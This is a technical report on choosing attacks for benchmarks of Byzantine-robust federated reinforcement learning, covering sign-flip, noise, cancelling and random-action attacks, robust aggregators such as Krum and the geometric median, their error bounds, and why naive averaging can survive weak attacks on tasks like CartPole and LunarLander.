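# Choosing attacks strong enough to separate robust from naive learners in multi-agent reinforcement-learning benchmarks

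## Averaging learners, robust learners and faulty agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. This takes a great many trials, so several agents often share the work by exchanging what they have learned. One broken or hostile agent can then feed bad information to all the others. Researchers have proposed methods meant to keep learning despite such agents, and they usually support a proposal with a benchmark, in which they attack a protected team and an unprotected team on a standard task and compare the results. If the attack is too weak to hurt the unprotected team, the protected team has no room to do better, and the comparison shows little about the method.

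### Policies, returns and gradients

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that takes in the current state of the task and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt at the task, and a trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in it. The return R(τ) is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, though in training later rewards usually count for slightly less than earlier ones. J(θ) is the policy's expected, or average, return, and learning means changing θ to increase J(θ).

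Policy-gradient methods do this by estimating which way is uphill:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ | θ) ]

Here p(τ | θ) is the probability that the policy produces the trajectory τ, and E is the average over all trajectories the policy might produce. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(τ | θ) makes that trajectory more likely, and the return multiplies this direction. Episodes with high returns therefore shift the policy strongly towards repeating them, while poor episodes shift it only weakly or, if the return is negative, away from repeating them. The agent cannot compute the full average, so it plays a batch of episodes, averages over those, and takes a small step θ ← θ + η · (estimated gradient), where η is the step size.

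The gradient estimate is noisy, so two batches from the same policy can give quite different gradients. Playing more episodes reduces the noise but takes time and money, which makes a team of agents appealing.

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, federated reinforcement learning with a central server. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to every agent. Each agent plays a batch of episodes in its own copy of the task, computes a gradient and returns only that gradient, so the raw trajectories, which might be medical records, stay with the agent. The server combines the gradients, updates the single shared policy and starts the next round. One agent's actions never affect another agent's copy of the task.

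A server is also a single point of failure. Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) removed the server in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*. Every agent instead sends its gradient to every other agent and combines the gradients it receives. But a faulty agent can then send different gradients to different recipients, which makes the honest agents' policies drift apart. Each step therefore ends with several rounds of an agreement procedure, and each round at least halves the upper bound on the distance between the honest agents' parameters.

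### Faulty agents and what they send

A naive learner is a collaborative method that combines agents' gradients by taking their mean, with no protection against faulty messages. It works well when the agents are honest, because their independent errors partly cancel.

A Byzantine agent is one that may send anything, through malfunction or malice, and may collude with others. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing, in which commanders must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Jordan and colleagues allow for a very strong single adversary that controls all the Byzantine agents, knows the algorithm, and sees every agent's internal state and messages. The adversary cannot alter or delay messages between honest agents. The corrupted fraction, α, is the share of agents that are Byzantine.

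A robust learner replaces the mean with a robust aggregator, a rule that limits how far a minority of bad vectors can move the result. The filter that Fan and colleagues built discards gradients that lie too far from a central one and averages the rest. Jordan and colleagues define the property more generally, requiring the expected squared distance between the aggregate and the honest agents' mean to stay below a constant times α times the average squared distance between pairs of honest messages. This bound depends only on how many agents are faulty and how much the honest ones disagree, however large the faulty messages are.

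Such guarantees hold only if α, the fraction of Byzantine agents, is below a limit. The limit is one half with a server and one quarter in the serverless method of Jordan and colleagues. Fan and colleagues accordingly ran their experiments with 3 Byzantine agents out of 10, and Jordan and colleagues with 3 out of 13.

Between them, the two groups used four fixed attacks that recur throughout this literature:

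- In the random-action attack, Byzantine agents ignore the shared policy, act at random and report the gradients that result.
- In the large-noise attack, they send high-variance random vectors in place of gradients.
- In the sign-flip attack, they compute the true gradient and send it multiplied by a negative number, −2.5 in the experiments of Fan and colleagues.
- In the cancelling attack, which Jordan and colleagues call AvgZero, they choose their messages so that the average of all messages comes out close to zero.

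Unlike in the other attacks, an agent in the random-action attack still does its calculations correctly, but on episodes that the policy did not generate. Fan and colleagues use this attack to imitate a hardware failure. The cancelling attack requires the most information, because the attackers must know, or guess well, what the honest agents are about to send.

### Three control tasks

Fan and colleagues ran their experiments on three simulated tasks, CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah, and Jordan and colleagues used the first two. The rules below are for the current versions in Gymnasium, the software library that supplies all three, and come from its *Cart Pole*, *Lunar Lander* and *Half Cheetah* pages.

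| Task | Actions | Reward | Longest episode | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push the cart left or right | +1 for every step | 500 steps | Pole more than 12° from upright, or cart more than 2.4 units from the centre |
| LunarLander | Fire the left, right or main engine, or none | More for being near the pad, slow, upright and on its legs; less for firing engines | 1,000 steps | Crashing, leaving the screen, or coming to rest |
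| HalfCheetah | Six joint torques, each between −1 and 1 | Forward speed, minus a charge for large torques | 1,000 steps | Nothing |

In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the return is the number of steps it survives. Dropping the pole ends the episode, so the agent loses only the points it would have earned in the remaining steps. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) reports a mean return of 23.1 for a randomly initialised policy over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 12.7. A trained policy consistently reaches the cap of 500 steps. The expert policy in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) scored 500 in each of 1,000 episodes. The return on this task therefore can't distinguish between two learners that both reach 500, however else they differ.

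LunarLander penalizes mistakes more directly. The agent has to bring a small craft down on a landing pad, and the reward for the last step is −100 if it crashes and +100 if it comes to rest. Each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points. Returns can therefore fall far below zero, and Gymnasium counts an episode as a solution at 200 or more. The returns of trained policies vary a good deal with the training. The expert in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* averaged 232.8, with a standard deviation of 73.8, while *RoAd-RL* (2026), a robustness benchmark, reports 273.4 for DQN and only 122.5 for PPO, two common algorithms, both on default settings. For the bottom of the scale, the nearest figures come from unskilled play rather than random play. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) lists 100 episodes from a deliberately mediocre policy,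 with returns between −196 and 284, and another 100 from non-expert human players, with a lowest return of −419. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a basic policy-gradient method reaches returns close to 300 on LunarLander, but only after much more training than CartPole needs.

HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged robot that should run forwards as fast as it can. Episodes never end early, so a robot that falls over loses only the distance it might have covered, though moving backwards earns negative reward. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives −289 for a random policy and 10,574 as the "optimal" score, but *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) reports a 95th percentile of 16,100 across its own runs and a best of 21,400. The task has no official pass mark or stated upper limit, as *Evolutionary Discovery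 of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Returns also depend on episode length. Fan and colleagues trained on episodes of 500 steps and tested on episodes of 1,000, so test returns could be roughly twice as high.

Because these scales differ so much, raw point losses cannot be compared across tasks. A loss of 100 points is a fifth of the maximum score on CartPole, half the pass mark on LunarLander, and about one per cent of the gap between the random and "optimal" scores on HalfCheetah.

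### Four curves and two measures

Jordan and colleagues present their results as learning curves, with the honest agents' average return plotted against the number of episodes each agent has played. They averaged every curve over 10 independent runs. A useful comparison needs four of them:

- a lone learner, which works without a team and so without attackers;
- a clean team, in which every agent is honest and the method is plain averaging;
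- an attacked naive team, which averages with Byzantine agents among its members;
- an attacked robust team, which faces the same attack with a robust aggregator.

The gap between the lone learner and the clean team measures the benefit of cooperation on the task. The lone learner also sets a minimum standard for the robust method, since an honest agent has no reason to join a team that learns more slowly than it would alone. If the naive team's curve under attack drops well below the clean team's, the attack has done damage that a better aggregator might have prevented.

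Two numbers summarise the curves, and it is easy to mix them up. Degradation concerns one learner: its clean return minus its own return under attack. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, score attacks in exactly this way. Separation concerns two learners: the robust learner's return under attack minus the naive learner's, on the same task, with the same attack and the same training budget. A little algebra connects them:

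separation = (robust clean return − naive clean return) + (naive degradation − robust degradation)

The two measures agree only when both learners do equally well without an attack. An example with invented numbers shows how they can disagree.

| Invented case | Naive return, clean → attacked | Robust return, clean → attacked | Degradation, naive / robust | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly protection | 500 → 480 | 450 → 445 | 20 / 5 | −35 |
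| Better learner anyway | 300 → 290 | 400 → 370 | 10 / 30 | +80 |
| Attack that beats both | 500 → 100 | 500 → 120 | 400 / 380 | +20 |

When protection lowers the robust learner's score by 50 points even without an attack, that learner finishes behind despite losing less to the attack. Where one learner is better to begin with, it loses three times as much as its rival and still finishes 80 points ahead, but it led by 100 before the attack, so its final lead is not evidence that its defence works. The attack that beats both learners severely degrades their scores but barely separates them.

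Degradation can be negative. Zheng and Chen report −57.19 for plain averaging in one of their LunarLander experiments, which means the attacked team ended with a higher return than the clean one. With three runs per setting this may be chance, but faulty messages can also help now and then. Jordan and colleagues point out that added noise sometimes speeds up learning by making agents explore more. Readers also cannot tell from degradations alone which learner did better under attack, because that depends on the clean returns as well.

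For the same reason, a full account needs a fifth curve, from a clean run of the robust method. The other four show the naive team's degradation and the separation between the teams, but not the robust team's degradation. Fan and colleagues plot the fifth curve alongside the robust method's attacked curve, and Jordan and colleagues show it in a separate figure.

The attacks described so far take place during training. The bad messages do harm by degrading the policy, and no attacker takes part in the test that follows. Fan and colleagues, for example, let the server's current policy play 10 episodes by itself. An attack may also begin late, as in one experiment in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) where it starts midway through training, but it still works through the updates. In an attack on a finished team, the policies are already fixed, and the attacker takes control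 of a team member or tampers with what that member observes. If the agents share one world, a bad action then hurts the others immediately, with no averaging in between. A method that withstands one kind of attack may have no defence against the other, so results from the two should be treated separately.

In Jordan and colleagues' training experiments, random actions broke the unprotected averaging team on LunarLander but barely affected it on CartPole. The robust team also learned well under attack on CartPole, but because the averaging team did too, that result doesn't show that the robust method protects against the attack.

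## What faulty messages do to an average and to a robust aggregate

Let h be the mean of the honest agents' messages and b the mean of the Byzantine agents' messages. With a corrupted fraction α, a naive learner updates its policy along

average = (1 − α) · h + α · b

Nothing limits the size of b, so attackers who know h can turn the average into any vector t by setting b to (t − (1 − α)h)/α. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that even one attacker can do this, and *Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) warns that a single attacker may make training fail completely. The fixed attacks in benchmarks are cruder, and some don't even change the direction of the average.

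### The fixed attacks in numbers

Suppose that all honest agents send exactly the same gradient g, so that h = g.

| Attack | Faulty agents | Each one sends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip, factor −1 | 3 of 10 | −g | 0.40g |
| Sign-flip, factor −2.5 | 3 of 10 | −2.5g | −0.05g |
| Sign-flip, factor −2.5 | 3 of 13 | −2.5g | 0.19g |
| Cancelling | 3 of 13 | −3.33g | 0 |
| Large noise | 3 of 13 | Random numbers with standard deviation s | 0.77g plus noise of about 0.13s |

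In a sign-flip attack with factor −c, the average is (1 − α − αc)g. It points backwards only if c is greater than (1 − α)/α, which is 2.33 for 3 attackers out of 10. Fan and colleagues chose a factor of −2.5, just past that threshold. For 3 attackers out of 13, the threshold rises to 3.33, so a factor of −2.5 would no longer reverse the average. The cancelling attack sets c exactly at the threshold, so each of the 3 attackers sends −10/3 times the honest mean.

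Large noise instead leaves the direction of the honest part unchanged and adds a random number to each coordinate, the entry for one policy parameter. Independent errors partly cancel, so three attackers contribute √3 · s/13, or about 0.13s, to the average. This exceeds the honest part of a coordinate only if s is more than about 5.8 times the honest entry. The attackers also need a large s because the noise pushes in a new direction each round.

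The random-action attack has no such formula, because its b depends on what happens in the random episodes.

In practice, honest gradients are noisy, and agents that flip the sign pass on their noise too. If every agent's noise is independent and equally large, multiplying the faulty agents' gradients by −1 leaves the average of 10 agents with as much noise as in a clean team but only 0.4 times the signal. With a factor of −2.5, the noise is about 1.6 times as large as in a clean team and the signal almost vanishes. The policy then changes mostly at random instead of getting steadily worse.

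### Why a shorter average may do little harm

With plain gradient steps, an average of 0.4g would mean learning at 40 per cent of the normal speed. But both Fan and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales its steps. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running mean m of recent gradients and a running mean v of their squares, and moves the parameter by roughly

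η · m / √v

Multiplying every gradient by 0.4 multiplies both m and √v in Adam by 0.4, so the step stays the same. An attack that only shortens the average may therefore barely slow the naive learner. An average of −0.05g is much more dangerous with Adam than with plain gradient steps, because Adam would take full-sized steps in the wrong direction, while plain steps would be a twentieth of their normal size. Under the cancelling attack, Adam would magnify the remaining noise.

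This is an inference from Adam's formula. Both groups used Adam in all their experiments, so they have no runs with plain steps for comparison. The inference also has limits, since shortening the signal without shortening the noise still makes Adam's steps less reliable. If an attack begins midway, the steps do shrink for a while, because v still reflects the earlier, larger gradients. The method in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is exactly independent of scale, because the server divides the combined vector by its length before each step.

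An attack meant to break averaging should therefore reverse the signal or bury it in noise.

### What makes an aggregator robust

As a formula, the condition that Jordan and colleagues set for a robust aggregator is

E‖A − h‖² ≤ C · α · D²

where A is the aggregator's output, C a constant and D² the expected squared distance between two honest messages, averaged over all pairs. Plain averaging fails this test, since its error is α‖b − h‖ and b can be anything.

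If all honest agents send the same gradient, D is zero and A must equal that gradient, so none of the attacks in the table would affect a robust learner. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, use this requirement as a sanity check for a closely related definition and compare it to majority voting. When honest agents send different gradients, attackers have some room to move A. If σ² bounds the variance of a gradient from one episode and each agent averages N episodes, D² is at most 2σ²/N, so larger batches leave attackers less room.

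Krum, a common building block for such aggregators, returns the single agent's message with the smallest sum of squared distances to its (1 − α)K closest messages, counting itself, where K is the number of agents. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all messages. Jordan and colleagues print a formula that squares these distances, but that would give the mean. Each message, faulty or not, pulls on the geometric median with the same strength however far away it is.

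Take a policy with one parameter and ten agents. Seven honest agents send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three attackers send −2.5 each. The mean is −0.05. Krum returns 1.0, and any point between 0.8 and 0.9 is a geometric median. If the attackers send −1,000,000 instead, the mean falls to about −300,000 while the other two results don't change. The attackers would do more damage to Krum by sending 0.7, which looks honest and would make Krum return 0.8.

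Neither Krum nor the geometric median meets the definition by itself. As α approaches zero, so does the permitted error, so the output has to approach the honest mean, which one agent's message generally does not. Bucketing fixes this by sorting the messages at random into small groups, averaging each group, and applying the rule to the group averages. Averaging cancels some of the honest noise, while each faulty message corrupts at most one group. Jordan and colleagues set the group size to α_max/α, rounded down, where α_max is the largest fraction of faulty agents the rule tolerates (1/4 for Krum and 1/2 for the geometric median). With 3 faulty agents out of 13, the geometric median gets groups of two, but Krum gets groups of one, so bucketing has no effect on it.

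Fan and colleagues built their distance filter on a stricter assumption, that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance σ of the true one. Two honest messages are then at most 2σ apart. The server finds the messages that have more than half of all messages within 2σ, averages them, and takes the one nearest to that average as a centre. It discards every message more than 2σ from the centre and averages the rest. Fan and colleagues calculate that the filter keeps every honest message, and that any faulty message it keeps is at most 3σ from the true gradient.

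The server first tries a smaller radius, 2σ√(V/B), where B is the number of episodes per agent and V = 2 log(2K/δ) depends on a permitted failure probability δ. With the paper's CartPole settings and 16 episodes, this radius is about two-thirds of the full one. If too few messages fall inside it, the server uses the full radius, 2σ.

### The error that remains

For their method with a server, Jordan and colleagues prove a limit on the expected squared length of the gradient. The limit applies to the policy that the method outputs, which it picks at random from all the rounds of training, and not to the last one. One part of the limit shrinks as training goes on. The other part is of order

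(σ²/N) · (α + 1/K)

The 1/K term is sampling noise, which a larger team reduces. The α term is the error the attack adds, and adding agents does not reduce it if the faulty share stays the same. Larger batches reduce both. For 3 faulty agents out of 13, the bracket is 0.31, compared with 1 for a lone learner, so in theory an agent does better by joining the team even under attack, at least if the hidden constants are similar. The method without a server has the same terms plus a small one for the remaining disagreement between agents.

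Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give a reason to think that the α term reflects a real limit and not just a weakness of the proof. Attackers can hide a small push inside the noise of the honest messages in every round, and the pushes add up. For a family of simple minimisation problems, any method that ignores which agent sent what in earlier rounds keeps an error of at least order ασ². Memory can help if the same agents stay faulty throughout, but Jordan and colleagues allow the faulty agents to change from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the limit then applies to methods with memory too.

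Fan and colleagues' bound has a sampling term, 8σ²/((1 − α)²KB), and an attack term, 96α²σ²V/((1 − α)²B). With 3 faulty agents out of 10 and the δ of 0.6 from their experiments, the attack term is more than 70 times the sampling term. The bound is too loose to predict a learning curve. It also doesn't strictly cover the experiments, because the theorem holds only when δ is at most 1/(5KB), about 0.001 for 10 agents and 16 episodes.

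A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a high return, because it means that small changes no longer improve the policy much, which can be true of even a poor policy. Ganesh and colleagues bound the shortfall in return itself, but only under further assumptions about how well the policy network can represent good behaviour and how it responds to its parameters.

### Why the limit is one half with a server and one quarter without

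Suppose half the agents send g and the other half send −g. The server cannot tell which half is honest, so any answer is wrong in at least one of the two cases. When fewer than half the agents are faulty, the honest agents are a majority, and rules such as the geometric median can exploit this majority.

Without a server, the agents also have to keep their policies close to one another. In the agreement procedure of Jordan and colleagues, each agent sends its new parameters to all the others. If f of the K agents are faulty, each agent then picks the K − f received vectors with the smallest maximum pairwise distance and adopts their mean.

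A short calculation shows where the quarter comes from. Let D now be the largest distance between two honest agents' parameters. The honest vectors themselves form a group of the right size, so no agent chooses a group wider than D. But a faulty agent can send different vectors to different recipients. In the worst case, two honest agents each include f faulty vectors and each leave out a different f honest ones. Their groups then differ in 2f places. Pair the differing honest vectors with each other, at most D apart, and the faulty ones with each other, at most 2D apart because both lie within D of some honest vector that the groups share. The two means therefore differ by at most

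3f · D / (K − f)

This is smaller than D only if f is less than K/4. A team of 13 can therefore tolerate three faulty agents.

Searching for the tightest group is practical for 13 agents, with 286 groups of ten to compare, but the number of groups grows exponentially with team size. Jordan and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation, in which each agent keeps the vectors closest to its own. It works only if fewer than one fifth of the agents are faulty, which means at most two out of 13.

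### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Krum throws away most of the benefit of a team. The mean of 13 independent, equally noisy gradients has one-thirteenth of the variance of a single gradient, but Krum returns just one of them. Other rules keep more of the averaging. Farhadkhani and colleagues compare rules by a coefficient λ, defined so that the output is never further from the honest mean than λ times the largest distance between two honest messages. Their formulas give these values for 13 agents and a policy with at least a few dozen parameters:

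| Rule | What it returns | λ, set for no faulty agents | λ, set for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | Mean of the tightest group | 0 | 0.60 |
| Trimmed mean | Mean of each coordinate without its f highest and f lowest values | 0 | 1.90 |
| Geometric median | Point with the smallest total distance | 2 | 2.05 |
| Krum (a variant) | One agent's message | 2 | 2.20 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Median of each coordinate | 3.61 | 4.11 |
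| Lower limit for any rule | | 0 | 0.30 |

These are worst-case limits, and the usual error may be much smaller. The zeros also hold only if the designer knows that nobody is faulty. If the designer sets the rule for three faulty agents, the trimmed mean drops six of the 13 values in every coordinate, even when all 13 are honest.

A median can also have an error that adding more agents doesn't remove. Karimireddy and colleagues consider an odd number of honest messages, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. In their second example, the noise is skewed, with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and the gap remains however many messages arrive. Policy gradients could plausibly have the same problem when most of the useful signal comes from rare successes, because a median would tend to treat those successes as outliers. If each agent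 averages many episodes before sending its message, the noise becomes more symmetrical, which should reduce the problem.

Fan and colleagues' filter loses almost no statistical efficiency in a clean run, because the server keeps all the messages and takes their ordinary mean if they lie close together. But the filter needs a good estimate of σ, since too small a value would make it discard honest messages.

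In Jordan and colleagues' server method, the server uses the other agents only in occasional rounds with large batches. In the rounds between, it relies on its own small batch, because their analysis suggests that with small batches the bias from robust aggregation would outweigh the benefit of the extra data.

According to *Fault Tolerant ML*, the computation needed for an average grows in proportion to the number of agents, while for Krum it grows with the square of that number. This difference hardly matters for teams of 10 or 13. The robust aggregate's statistical disadvantage matters more for a benchmark, because it lowers the robust learner's clean return.

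### Why a guarantee does not imply separation

Researchers usually prove these results for attackers who know everything. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) gives the usual justification that a method able to withstand such attackers will also withstand weaker ones. That reasoning applies only to the robust learner. Some attack can always ruin averaging, but the attack in a particular benchmark may not.

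The sign-flip attack with a factor of −1 is a simple example. With 3 attackers out of 10 and little noise, the average still points in the right direction, and Adam restores most of the average's lost length. A naive learner and a robust learner might therefore both learn normally. The separation would then be close to zero, even though every theorem about the robust learner held. The same is true of stronger-sounding guarantees, such as the one in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which covers colluding agents that report fake data of any size.

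Random-action attackers have less freedom than agents that forge their messages, because they calculate their gradients from real episodes. Under the assumptions of Jordan and colleagues, the length of any such gradient is at most HG(R + |C_b|)/(1 − γ). Here H is the episode length, R is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and C_b is an optional baseline subtracted from the return. G limits how fast an action's log-probability can change with the parameters. With their CartPole settings and no baseline, the bound is 500,000 times G. This is too high to protect averaging, so whether averaging still works under random actions depends on the gradients those actions typically produce.

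## Why random actions can leave averaging unharmed

Random-action agents apply the policy-gradient formula to episodes that the shared policy did not generate, which is why Fan and colleagues call their gradients false. How much this harms a naive learner depends largely on the rewards, as a very small task can show.

### A task with two actions

In an example invented for this report, an episode has one step and two possible actions, a good one with reward r_good and a bad one with reward r_bad. The policy chooses the good action with probability p. Its only parameter, θ, is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the good action. As θ increases, log p changes at the rate 1 − p, and the log-probability of the bad action changes at the rate −p.

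An honest agent takes the good action with probability p, so its expected gradient is

p · r_good · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · r_bad · p = p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)

This is positive whenever the good action pays more. A random-action agent takes each action half the time but uses the same two rates, so its expected gradient is

½ · r_good · (1 − p) − ½ · r_bad · p

Suppose 10 honest agents and 3 random-action agents average their gradients, with no sampling noise. The policy either settles where the average gradient is zero or ends up always choosing one of the two actions.

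| Rewards, good / bad | Baseline | Random agent's gradient | Where the team ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | None | 0.5 − 0.5p | p = 1 |
| 1 / 0.5 | None | 0.5 − 0.75p | p = 0.89 |
| 1 / 0.9 | None | 0.5 − 0.95p | p = 0.61 |
| 1 / 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.025 | p = 1 |
| −0.9 / −1 | None | 0.95p − 0.45 | p = 1 from a start above 0.39, p = 0 from a start below it |

With rewards of 1 and 0, the random agents push the policy only towards the good action, because the bad one earns nothing and so adds nothing to the gradient. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, they reinforce both actions almost equally, which pulls the policy back towards choosing at random. The honest agents pull towards the good action, but their gradient contains only the 0.1 difference between the rewards. A robust learner would reach p = 1 in every row, since all the honest messages are identical. Averaging also reaches p = 1 in the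 first row, so separation there is zero. In the third row, separation is 0.039, most of the 0.05 difference in expected reward between choosing at random and choosing perfectly.

The random agent's gradient has a simpler form if "gap" stands for r_good − r_bad and "level" for the average of the two rewards, minus any baseline:

gap/4 + level · (½ − p)

The gap term always helps. The level term vanishes at p = ½, where the policy acts at random and a random-action agent is effectively honest, and grows as the policy becomes more decisive. Random actions therefore do harm when the difference in reward between actions is small compared with the overall level of reward. The number of attackers matters much less. With 7 honest agents instead of 10, the team in the third row would settle at 0.59 instead of 0.61.

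If the rewards are 1 and 0.9, random agents alone would bring p to 1/1.9, or about 0.53, because each action's random probability is weighted by its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives the general rule that, when all rewards are positive, a policy learning from another policy's data without correction moves towards a reward-weighted version of that policy.

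An agent that accounted for its random actions could multiply each reward by the policy's probability of the chosen action divided by ½, which would make its expected gradient equal the honest one. Both Fan and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues use such importance weights to compare an earlier policy with the current one. A faulty agent that ignores the policy does not make this correction.

Jordan and colleagues suggest that on simple tasks, naive teams often also withstand agents that add noise to their rewards or randomly flip their sign. The two-action task shows why these attacks are weak. Zero-mean noise that doesn't depend on the action leaves the agent's expected gradient unchanged. Flipping the sign half the time makes the expected gradient zero, so the agent contributes only noise.

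### What a baseline changes

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the usual proof that subtracting a constant baseline from the rewards doesn't change an honest agent's expected gradient. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so when the policy changes, the changes in those probabilities sum to zero. In the two-action task, the expected gradient contains the baseline multiplied by p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p, which is zero. The baseline affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, and designers choose it to minimize that noise.

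For a random-action agent, the corresponding sum is ½(1 − p) − ½p, or ½ − p, which is zero only when the policy is also random. The baseline therefore changes the direction of the agent's push. With a baseline of 0.95, the two rewards become 0.05 and −0.05, so the level is zero, leaving a constant push of 0.025 towards the good action.

Too high a baseline makes the level negative, so the random agents push the policy away from chance and towards whichever action it already prefers. For example, a baseline of 1.9 turns rewards of 1 and 0.9 into −0.9 and −1 (the last row of the table). From a start at p = 0.3, the team would then choose the bad action more and more often.

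*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes the same trade-off. Lowering the baseline until no adjusted reward is negative makes learning stable, but it also keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a method that deliberately shifts the baseline and finds that the shift acts like an additional instruction to imitate the source of the data. Imitation is a useful caution if the source is a competent policy, but in the random-action attack the source is a random policy.

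In longer tasks, the effect also depends on whose baseline an agent subtracts. Suppose the honest agents' CartPole policy survives for 400 steps and random play survives for about 23. If every agent subtracts 400, the random agents' level is strongly negative, and they reinforce whatever the policy already does. If each agent instead subtracts the average of its own batch, their level is close to zero and mostly the gap remains.

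Jordan and colleagues allow for a baseline in their formulas, but neither they nor Fan and colleagues list a baseline value among their settings. A benchmark that doesn't specify this value omits something that could determine whether the naive learner fails.

### Short episodes and small gradients

CartPole's rewards are all positive, so the level term should pull a team without a baseline towards chance. But the length of the episodes probably makes this pull much weaker.

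Jordan and colleagues use an estimator called GPOMDP, which credits each reward only to the actions taken up to that point. If G is the greatest length of one action's log-probability gradient, the reward at step 1 contributes at most G, the reward at step 2 at most 2G, and so on. The gradient for an episode of T steps is therefore no longer than G · T(T + 1)/2, ignoring the slight discount on later rewards. For the 23 steps that a randomly initialised policy lasts on average, this bound is 276G, far below the general limit of 500,000G.

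Honest agents send much larger gradients once they can balance the pole. For a 500-step episode, the limit on the gradient's length is 125,250G. The contributions of different actions partly cancel, but the gradient would still typically be about 6,500 times as long as a single action's. The random agents' messages may then be too small to matter much. This comparison slightly overstates the honest agents' advantage, since much of their gradient is noise that averages out over many rounds, while the random agents' pull persists. But if that pull makes the policy worse, honest episodes become shorter and the honest agents have a strong signal to correct it.

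The two-action task can represent this if honest and random agents receive different rewards. Suppose random play lasts another 12 steps after a good push and 9 after a bad one. If the honest agents' gap were also 3 steps, the team would settle at p = 0.75. But a competent policy may lose far more from a bad push, and if the honest agents' gap were 100 steps, the team would settle at p = 0.987. These numbers are invented too, but they show how averaging can be protected when honest episodes are much longer than random ones.

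In CartPole, any remaining damage may also have little effect on returns. A policy that occasionally pushes the wrong way can often correct itself on the next step, and because returns are capped, teams that both reach the cap get the same return even if one has the better policy.

### When random play ranks actions correctly

The gap term helps only if the actions' values under random play rank them in the right order. This is less obvious in a longer task, because the agent keeps acting at random after the action in question. An action's Q-value is the expected total reward from taking it in a given state and then following some policy, here the random one. An action that is excellent when followed by skilled play might have a poor Q-value under random play.

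Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how often this happens in 155 deterministic, mostly shortened tasks from 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They listed every reachable state so that they could calculate the random policy's Q-values exactly. In 104 of the tasks, always choosing the action with the highest of these Q-values was optimal.

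Within five million steps per task, PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 tasks with this property (77 per cent) and in 15 of the other 51 (29 per cent). Random play therefore contains a surprising amount of information about good play, especially on tasks that ordinary algorithms solve easily.

To turn this into a measure of difficulty, Laidlaw and colleagues use a simple algorithm that fixes one action at a time. From the state it has reached, it tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes m episodes at random after each, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. With n possible actions, the effective horizon is

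H = min over k of (k + log_n m_k)

where m_k is the number of random episodes per sequence that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For an episode of T steps, the algorithm needs T² · n^H steps of play in all. H is roughly how far ahead it must search exhaustively before random play becomes a good enough guide.

H depends heavily on the pattern of rewards. If only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns a point, H hardly grows with the length of the episode, even when all the points arrive at the end. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, and PPO and DQN both solve the task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives a bound of more than 10²⁵ steps. Over the tasks that PPO solved, predictions based on H had a rank correlation of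 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

When rewards are never negative, an upper limit on H depends on the ratio

(Q-value × best possible return) / gap²

so a small gap beside a high level makes a task harder in this theory too. The ratio is 1 for rewards of 1 and 0 in the two-action task, and 100 for rewards of 1 and 0.9. The reason is different, however. Laidlaw and colleagues are concerned with how many random episodes it takes to detect a small difference, whereas the pull towards chance remains even with unlimited episodes.

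A correct ranking therefore cannot by itself protect a naive team. Random agents in the 1 and 0.9 case leave the actions correctly ranked but still hold the team at 0.61. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm picks the better action, while a policy gradient without a baseline also reinforces the worse one. Their algorithm replays the good actions it has already found before it acts at random. Random-action attackers act at random from the first step, so the information they provide is mostly about states that beginners reach.

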